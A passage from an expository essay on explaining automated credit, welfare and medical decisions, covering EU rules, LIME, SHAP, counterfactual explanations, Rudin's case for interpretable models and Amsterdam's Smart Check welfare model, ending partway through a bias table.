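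The member states appear to have rejected the changes to Article 22 early on. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found that the Council's first compromise text had dropped them. EDRi welcomed this but warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that other parts of the package remained dangerous. The Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv criticised the Council's general direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* as a retreat from the promised simplification of the GDPR.

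The Council announced its final negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will now negotiate with Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 could still change in those talks, since members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (GDPR-OMNIBUS, *Data Privacy Ranking*).

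The UK kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU but has already relaxed it. Since February 2026, UK law has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data.

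## Explaining a black box after the fact

A bank that has to explain a refusal must first find out what its software did, whatever happens to Article 22. If the software adds up the results of 500 decision trees, nobody can work that out by reading it. The usual workaround is a separate program that runs many altered versions of the refused application through the model, records how the output changes, and condenses the results into something short enough for a person to read. This is called a post hoc explanation, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model did. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning is different because it comes from the chatbot itself rather than from a separate method.

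Many such methods exist, but most of the debate is about LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search.

### LIME: a simple formula for one small region

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one case, much as a winding road is nearly straight over ten metres. For the woman whose bank refused her a loan, the method would work like this:

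1. The program invents, say, 5,000 applicants by varying the facts about her.
2. It runs each of them through the bank's model and records the score.
3. It gives each invented applicant an importance of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from her and σ sets how quickly importance falls with distance.
4. It fits a short formula that reproduces the recorded scores as closely as possible, with errors on the most important applicants counting most.
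5. It reports the numbers in that formula as the explanation.

If f is the bank's model and g is the short formula, step 4 chooses the g that minimises the sum of exp(−D²/σ²) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all invented applicants z. For people like her, the resulting formula might subtract about 35 points for each missed payment and about 1.5 for each percentage point of debt.

Someone has to choose σ. If it is 1, an invented applicant at distance 2 has an importance of 0.02, and the formula describes the real applicant's immediate surroundings. If σ is 2, the same invented applicant has an importance of 0.37, and the formula describes a much wider group of people. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that LIME's random sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. LIME's numbers also don't add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline,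 so a reader can't check whether the explanation leaves anything out.

### SHAP: dividing a prediction into shares

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each input a share of the gap between an applicant's result and an average one, and the shares add up to the whole gap. It adapts Lloyd Shapley's method from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners who contributed different things.

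The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The program calculates v(S) by taking the inputs in S from the applicant, filling in the others from a reference group of people, and averaging the model's outputs. The second bracket is therefore the difference that adding i makes. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

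Two inputs can be added in only two orders, so the calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose a model uses only the woman's income and postcode to estimate the probability that the bank will refuse her, and its estimate is 0.9. The reference group is all the bank's applicants. The model's average estimate is 0.2 with neither fact filled in from her application, 0.3 with only her income filled in, and 0.5 with only her postcode filled in.

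- If income comes first, it adds 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and postcode then adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.
- If postcode comes first, it adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and income then adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Income's share is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25. Postcode's share is the average of 0.6 and 0.3, which is 0.45. The two shares add up to 0.70, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. Because postcode has the larger share, the bank would tell her that her postcode was the main reason.

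Now keep the woman and the model, and compare her only with applicants from the poorer districts of her city.

| Facts taken from her application | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants from poorer districts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Postcode only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Share of income** | **0.25** | **0.30** |
| **Share of postcode** | **0.45** | **0.10** |

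The applicant's postcode explains most of why she did worse than applicants in general, but little of why she did worse than people with similar postcodes. In the second comparison, her income is the main reason. Both calculations are correct. If she suspects the bank of avoiding her neighbourhood, she needs the first comparison, but a bank that doesn't want to discuss this could give her the second.

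Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine three desirable properties: the shares add up to the gap, an absent input gets nothing, and an input whose contribution grows never gets a smaller share. This is an advantage over LIME, but the proof assumes a way of filling in missing inputs, so it doesn't establish which reference group to use.

SHAP also takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. With 30 inputs there are 2³⁰ groups, more than a billion, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample. Many programs also assume that the inputs are independent of one another. They may then combine the age of a 24-year-old with another applicant's 30 years in the same job, so the explanation depends partly on the model's output for people who can't exist.

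### Searching for a different outcome

LIME and SHAP give the applicant numbers. A counterfactual explanation tells her what would have had to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of someone refused a loan with an income of £30,000 who would have received it with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program starts from the real application x and looks for an altered one, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

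λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target y′ is the score she needed. The first term is large if the score for x′ is far from the target, and the second is large if x′ is very different from her real application. The program raises λ step by step until the score for x′ is close enough to the target.

How one measures the distance d matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the median absolute deviation of that fact, roughly how far a typical applicant is from the middle one. In the earlier example, where the woman scored 490 on the three-weight formula and needed 500, the typical spread might be one missed payment, 10 percentage points of debt and three years in the job.

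| Change that would have got her the loan | Plain distance | Distance divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 1 | 1 |
| Debts of 25 per cent of income instead of 30 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Eight years in her job instead of six | 2 | 0.67 |

The closest alternative is one fewer missed payment under the plain measure and a slightly smaller debt under the other. She can still reduce her debt, but she can't undo a missed payment. In an early test on law students' grades, Wachter and colleagues used an unsuitable measure, and the search produced alternatives in which one student had a grade average of 8.4 and another had a negative average.

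A single nearest counterfactual may not be the most useful one. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduces DiCE, a method that returns several varied, feasible alternatives, so an applicant could pick the one that suits her circumstances.

### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of disagreement between explanation methods. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same output. The interviewees expected LIME and SHAP to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction, though not to produce the same numbers. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation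 and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then tested six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 American defendants by seven facts each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven facts in broadly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on German loan data, which had 20 facts per applicant. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, while two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

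The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, 20 of whom had used explanation methods in their work, and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Later work has explained some of the disagreement without removing it. *The Attribution Impossibility* traced part of it to correlated inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models and found that the explanations differed even when the predictions were the same. This isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful explanations should reflect that. But it means the "main reason" given to an applicant may depend on which of two equally good models the bank happened to buy.

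*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) compared LIME and SHAP after sorting a numerical input, age, into bands. When the banding changed the model's output, SHAP's figure for age tended to change with it (a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76), but LIME's hardly did (about 0.10). LIME's explanations also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when the researchers reran the program. LIME may therefore look insensitive to the bands partly because random variation hides the effect, though the study could not separate this from other causes.

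*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more, which would spare data scientists from choosing between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both misrepresent how the model works, so a bank that trained its model this way would still have to check the explanations against the model.

### When the explainer and the applicant are opponents

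An engineer who gets three different explanations can investigate all three, but an applicant refused by a bank gets only the one the bank chooses. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on this difference. When everyone wants the system to work, as when a company and doctors develop a diagnostic tool together, the person explaining it has good reason to find the most informative method. A bank has no such reason if it expects the applicant to use the explanation against it.

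Opposed interests matter more because an outsider usually cannot tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for its output against which to check an explanation. Somebody has to choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself, and each choice has several defensible options. The bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and neither the applicant nor a judge can show that it picked wrongly.

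Their experiments show how much choice there is among explanations. In the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Fewer than half of those that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even when both models had reached the same decision. On medical data, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. SHAP explanations of a tumour classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random answers, so it is risky to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible.

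A provider can also deliberately produce misleading explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that the problem exists even when no one intends to mislead, because choosing among respectable ways of explaining a decision is enough to cause it. They conclude that an examiner with access to the system should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing refusal rates for different groups.

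I think this argument works well against LIME and SHAP but less well against counterfactuals. "Your postcode was the main reason" has no fixed meaning until somebody names the reference group, whereas an authority can test whether "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have had the loan" is true by running the altered application through the bank's model. This limits what the bank can claim, though it can still choose a true counterfactual that leaves out something worse.

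The advice to test the system directly also helps examiners more than applicants, because a test of refusal rates wouldn't reveal a mistake in one person's file. Regulators could reduce the bank's discretion by fixing the method and the reference group in advance, but the bank would keep some because regulators could hardly dictate the model as well.

### Whether explanations help people to reject wrong advice

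Explanations should also help users notice when a system is wrong. Much of the early work was motivated by this hope, but later experiments have mostly not found this benefit.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with the help of an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Plain-language explanations, shown to some participants, raised the rate at which people accepted correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. Some participants also saw the system's separate results from the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two results agreed, people followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was no more likely to be right when they did. When the results conflicted, people behaved as if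 they hadn't seen them.

In this experiment, explanations improved decisions overall because people rejected good advice less often. They might also help recruiters who ignore useful advice, like those in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. But Article 14 requires an overseer who can catch the system's mistakes, and the explanations didn't help people do that. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a similar result, in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations made no further difference.

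A fact-checking experiment gave a similar result. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict and stated certainty, and documents containing evidence. Some verdicts were right and others wrong. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and a third got no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the results of what appears to be the same experiment, with a little over 200 participants. All three groups relied too much on wrong verdicts, to about the same extent. Participants still rated the explanations as useful, so a company that only asked its staff whether they liked the explanations would be misled about whether they reduce overreliance.

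The form of an explanation also matters, and its effect varies between people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the explanation was in text, people with no experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion in 73.3 per cent of cases, and experienced people did so in 36.9 per cent. With bar charts, the figure for experienced people was higher, at 59.0 per cent. A bank that replaced its charts with text might therefore help staff who have experience of AI but mislead those who have none.

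None of these experiments involved professionals overseeing a high-risk system in their own job. A loan officer who sees the same kind of explanation every day may learn when to distrust it. But a provider who claims that explanations make human oversight effective has to explain why its users would do better than these participants did.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A company that still wants to use a post hoc method has to choose one. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, published by Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul in April 2026, ranks the ten methods that came up most often in 30 surveys covering more than 100. It scores each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

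A lawyer on the team decided which properties each part of the Act calls for. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The total is the average of the three group scores, each divided by five so that it lies between 0 and 1. A method scores zero if it can't serve the purpose at all, for example because it explains only single cases when a provider needs a description of the whole model. For the right to an explanation in Article 86, the scores for the three methods in this section are as follows.

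| Property (weight) | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: includes only factors that mattered (1) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Faithfulness: leaves out no factor that mattered (1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robustness: similar cases get similar explanations (1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness: resists manipulation (0.5) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Complexity: uses few factors (1) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **0.80** | **0.40** | **0.67** |

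SHAP ranked first for Article 86, for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84), and for the technical documentation under Article 11 (0.76). Anchors, a method that looks for short if-then rules, ranked second for Article 86 with 0.68.

These totals are less reliable than they look. ChatGPT drafted the scores, though Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one using the research literature. They checked that the ranking held when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but not how errors in the scores would affect it. SHAP's two top marks for faithfulness apply to exact calculations, but programs often estimate SHAP values instead. If both marks were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's total would drop to 0.67 and Anchors would overtake it.

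None of the seven properties covers the choice of reference group, either. SHAP gets a 4 for stability because its results are usually stable for a fixed model and input, but the woman's main reason changed from postcode to income with both fixed. The ranking also depends on the assumption that Article 86 requires a faithful account of the model's output, which is the disputed point about a decision's "main elements". Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score is not proof of compliance. The ranking is useful for ruling out LIME, at least on its own, but much less useful for assuring a bank that SHAP is enough.

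### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, co-written by Bordt and first published in June 2026, accepts much of this criticism. As a remedy, it proposes attaching a card to each explanation that states which conclusions the explanation supports and which it doesn't. The provider would then have to work this out instead of the applicant.

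In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would have got it with $14,000. She sets out to save the difference in two years. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her application, and that $14,000 will still be enough when she is 34. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a complicated model may violate either. The paper proves that a counterfactual is uninformative, in a precise mathematical sense, if it holds neither for small changes around the suggested alternative nor for people similar to the applicant.

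A card for another loan applicant, from the German data, advises saving at least 100 marks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as the applicant doesn't open a current account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job might. With the three-weight formula, a card could tell the woman that, with one missed payment, she would still have got the loan with debts of up to 45 per cent of her income. The counterfactual alone doesn't show her how high her debts could have been.

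The card for SHAP is meant to prevent a subtler misreading. Suppose a doctor sees that age has a share of −0.22 in the predicted heart risk of a 43-year-old and a share of about zero for patients of 53. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the same patient ten years older. But in one of the paper's examples, the shares rose with age while the prediction for the individual patient fell, because changing the age also changed the shares of other inputs. The card therefore shows how much the prediction changes for the 50 most similar patients when only age changes. If the range is very wide, the doctor knows not to draw that conclusion from the chart.

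*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) provides a theoretical basis for such checks. According to the explanation cards paper, it showed that explanations like SHAP's are informative only about models that are simple enough. A card can make this limitation visible but can't remove it.

The proposal still has unresolved problems. Nobody has yet tested whether applicants or doctors understand the cards. The loan card describes a single decision tree, and a bank could have read the conditions directly from that model. For 500 trees, the region in which the advice holds might be so small that the card would only show that the advice is useless. The bank also writes the card, so the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues described in 2022 remains. But a card contains more statements that an authority can check, and a bank that falsely claimed its advice was safe up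 to debts of 45 per cent would run a risk.

### Debugging, contestation and proof of fairness

These methods have worked best in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies with 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each photograph LIME had marked as important, only 3 did, and the number who suspected the snow rose from 12 to 25. The explanations only had to give the students an idea that an engineer could then test with a photograph of a wolf on grass, so they didn't have to be complete or unique.

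Counterfactuals are the most promising of the three for contesting a decision, and the Court of Justice has said, in a credit profiling case, that one could be a sufficient explanation. Wachter and colleagues saw them partly as a way to help people check their data for errors. An applicant should ask for several counterfactuals and for the conditions under which they hold. SHAP can also support a complaint, provided the bank names the reference group.

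Explanations can uncover some bias, but people expect too much of them as proof of fairness. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for German companies, recommends explainable AI as a way to uncover bias before it does harm and to lower liability risks. When Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals in the law-school data, the ones for the two Black students in their sample changed the student's race to white as well as the exam score, which was good evidence that the model used race against them. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because it describes only one of the ways to get a different result.

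*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that an audit based on post hoc explanations can't certify a model as fair. It points out that methods that give each input a share of the result may split it between a protected characteristic and the inputs correlated with it in a way that doesn't reflect what caused the result. A bank could show that nationality had a share of zero in every refusal and still be turning down creditworthy immigrants because of their postcodes. To find that out, an auditor would have to compare the bank's error rates for immigrants and for everyone else, which doesn't require explaining individual decisions.

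## Using models that people can read instead

A bank could avoid many of these difficulties by choosing a model that its analysts can read in the first place. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation of a black box is never completely faithful to it.
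2. In high-stakes decisions, people need to know what the model actually did, so that they can find its mistakes and allow for facts it didn't have.
3. For many of these decisions, a readable model can be as accurate as a black box.
4. Organisations should therefore not use black boxes for them.

### How well the premises hold up

Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if one matched the model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10 per cent, who can't tell that theirs is wrong. This argument works against a simple formula that stands in for a whole model, but less well against counterfactuals, which don't try to reproduce the model.

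Rudin replies that counterfactuals are not enough, because a judge or loan officer often has relevant information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. They could see that it is missing if they could read the model.

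Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. If each fact has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. For a model that uses three facts, the chance would be about 3 per cent.

The third premise matters most, because without it a bank could reply that it had chosen accuracy over readability. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth, at least for data in which each input means something by itself, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. Interpreting the results helped the team correct faulty data, which significantly improved the predictions. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a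 black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

Rudin suggests two possible rules for regulators. The stricter rule would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task. The AI Act contains neither rule and does not ban black boxes as a class. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) allows a small exception for cases where a black box is "absolutely necessary", but says there are probably none.

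### Three rules in place of 130 factors

Rudin's main example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

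A program called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list with the smallest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. A list of three rules that got 35 per cent of cases wrong would score 0.38 (0.35 + 0.03) and beat a list of ten rules that got 33 per cent wrong and scored 0.43 (0.33 + 0.10).

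According to Rudin, the three rules are as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, with similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. This supports the third premise less than it seems to, because it shows only that the rules are no worse than a tool already in use, not that they are accurate. COMPAS also isn't a product of machine learning, as Rudin says. Experts designed it, and people could probably read it if its owner published it. So the comparison shows that a short public rule can replace a long secret one, not that it can replace a neural network. The other research she cites is better evidence, because it found that readable methods and standard machine learning predicted reoffending about equally well under many definitions.

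Because the list is readable, anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no criminal record, and can object to that. The same flaw would be much harder to spot in a score built from 130 factors.

### Why accurate readable models might exist

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models in many fields, based on the "Rashomon set", which contains every model that predicts nearly as well as the best one. If L(f) is the error rate of a model f, L* is the lowest error rate found, and ε is a small tolerance, the set consists of all models with L(f) ≤ L* + ε.

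1. Any dataset is finite, so it usually can't single out one model as the best.
2. Many different models therefore often predict about equally well.
3. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.
4. So an accurate, readable model often exists.

A black-box credit model might make 200 mistakes on 1,000 old loans, and a readable one 205. The bank then has no good reason to prefer the black box on accuracy, so it may as well use the model it can read.

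The second step has some support, since very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. The third is more speculative, because thousands of neural networks might recognise faces equally well without any of them being simple. Rudin presents the argument as a theory still to be tested. Even where a simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computing. The argument gives a bank good reason to look for a readable model, though the bank may not find one.

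It also leaves the bank some discretion, since equally accurate readable models may give different reasons for the same refusal.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

Three rules are too crude for most lenders. The explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research, follows the data much more closely but is still readable. It estimates the probability p of a default from a sum:

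ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + a few terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Logistic regression multiplies each fact about the borrower by a fixed weight, so a third missed payment always counts as much as the first. In this model, each fact has its own curve, f, which can rise, flatten or dip to fit the data. The last terms cover pairs of facts whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

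The curves come from small decision trees. The program builds a tree that uses only missed payments and corrects a little of the model's error, then does the same with debt and each of the other inputs, and repeats the cycle many times. In an ordinary ensemble, a single tree can use several facts at once, so nobody can separate their effects. Here the program can add up all the trees for missed payments and plot the result as one curve. It can also plot each pair of facts as a coloured grid.

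The woman has two missed payments, debts of 30 per cent of her income and six years in her job. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20 per cent. With invented but plausible curves, the calculation of her risk might look like this:

| Part of the sum | Her application | With one missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | +0.7 | +0.1 |
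| Debt | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Years in job | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Missed payments and debt together | +0.3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−1.2** | **−2.1** |
| **Risk of default, 1 / (1 + e^(−total))** | **23%** | **11%** |

The clerk can tell the applicant that her missed payments counted most against her, partly because she also had debts. This explanation comes from the numbers that the model added up, so the bank doesn't need a second program to estimate how much each factor counted. The training program normally centres each curve on the average past borrower, so the numbers depend on that comparison, but it is the same for everyone and the bank can't change it to suit a particular refusal.

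A readable model can still take time to read. One with 15 inputs has 15 curves, plus the grids. If two inputs are correlated, as age and years in a job are, the program may also split their effect between the two curves fairly arbitrarily. The curves then show exactly what the model does, but they are a poor guide to what makes people default.

### Tables of records

Researchers have tested the third premise most thoroughly on tables, where each row is a case and each column records one fact about it. They often measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a defaulter, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

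*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which people can read, had the highest average AUC, at 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used programs that build large ensembles of decision trees, scored 0.9174 and 0.9168. The lead came from 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply that all three scored about 0.908 or 0.909. On this evidence, a readable model can perform about as well as a large ensemble. The paper's own two models, designed to be more compact, performed slightly less well, scoring 0.006 to 0.014 below the three leaders.

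Other recent comparisons found similar results, with some qualifications. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), explainable boosting machines ranked above XGBoost at predicting quantities such as prices, although a gap with black boxes in general remained. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced a readable neural network that matched the black boxes on two datasets and scored slightly below XGBoost on another. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a readable transformer, the type of network behind large language models, did about as well on tabular data as its black-box counterpart. Several of these papers proposed a new readable method, so their comparisons may favour it.

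In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines were again among the best at predicting quantities. Methods that aim for the shortest possible model took significantly longer to train, a drawback that Rudin had acknowledged. She thinks the extra computing time is justified because it matters little compared with a bad decision about someone's liberty or health.

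The main exception on tables is data in which many facts matter only in combination. If three drugs are harmless alone and in pairs but dangerous together, a model that only adds up the effects of single drugs and pairs can't represent the danger exactly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy on such data but remain competitive on tables in general, particularly small ones. It also says that ensembles of trees generally beat neural networks on tables, so a bank that buys a neural network for credit scoring may be giving up readability without gaining accuracy.

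### Images, sound and text

The third premise is much weaker for images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and neither does one of the thousands of measurements in a second of recorded speech, so a model with one curve per pixel would be readable but useless. Words have individual meanings, but the effect of each depends on the words around it, and often on far more than two words at once. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful.

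Rudin argues that even there, designers can build some readability into a network. Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs and adding up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from.

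Making the comparisons part of the calculation is an improvement on a separate explanation. But a deep network still computes how similar two birds' throats are. A birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched, but not necessarily whether it matched them by colour, shape or the lighting in the photographs.

The division is convenient for EU law in credit scoring and benefit claims, which mostly use tables, but not in hiring, where CVs are text. The supermarket's supplier would have to turn the CVs into a table of qualifications and years of experience before it could rank applicants with a readable model. If it used a language model to fill in the table, part of the system would still be a black box.

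### Accuracy before explanation: London's reply

The philosopher Alex John London objects to the demand for readable models in medicine, where images are common and mistakes can kill. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both, because experience and trials showed the drugs helped.

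London adds that relying too heavily on theories has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation. A rule that favours readable models will lead to more deaths wherever they are less accurate. If a black box finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a readable model finds 90, choosing the readable one means missing 500 more tumours among 10,000 patients who have them.

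London and Rudin disagree less than it may seem. The example of the 500 missed tumours depends on a gap in accuracy, and Rudin's third premise is that there often isn't one. For a risk score based on a table of blood results, both could accept the readable model. They disagree mainly about tasks such as reading scans, where London's assumption is more plausible than Rudin's.

The best reply is that a readable model can expose errors that accuracy figures hide. London discusses a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was the most accurate model they had, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the network to decide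 whom to send home might have discharged the patients who most needed care. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it.

London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it for a different decision. The remedy is to test each system in a specific use and approve it for that use, as regulators approve drugs.

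That is right about where the error lies, but a warning is still needed. Tests at ten more hospitals would probably have confirmed the prediction, because those hospitals would also have treated asthmatics intensively. The only test that would have revealed the danger was a trial in which the network influenced admissions, and that would have put patients at risk. A doctor looking at a curve or a weight for asthma could have raised the alarm beforehand. London's warning still applies to the rest of the model, since a doctor may mistake the correlation in a plausible curve for a cause.

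### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a readable model, Smart Check, in its welfare system. After SyRI and the childcare-benefits affair, the city wanted a model that could help detect incorrect welfare applications, treat people fairly and be open to inspection. Caseworkers were choosing which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. With Smart Check, the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate.

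The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine over more opaque alternatives, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

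The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show that the result depends heavily on the measure used.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
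|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

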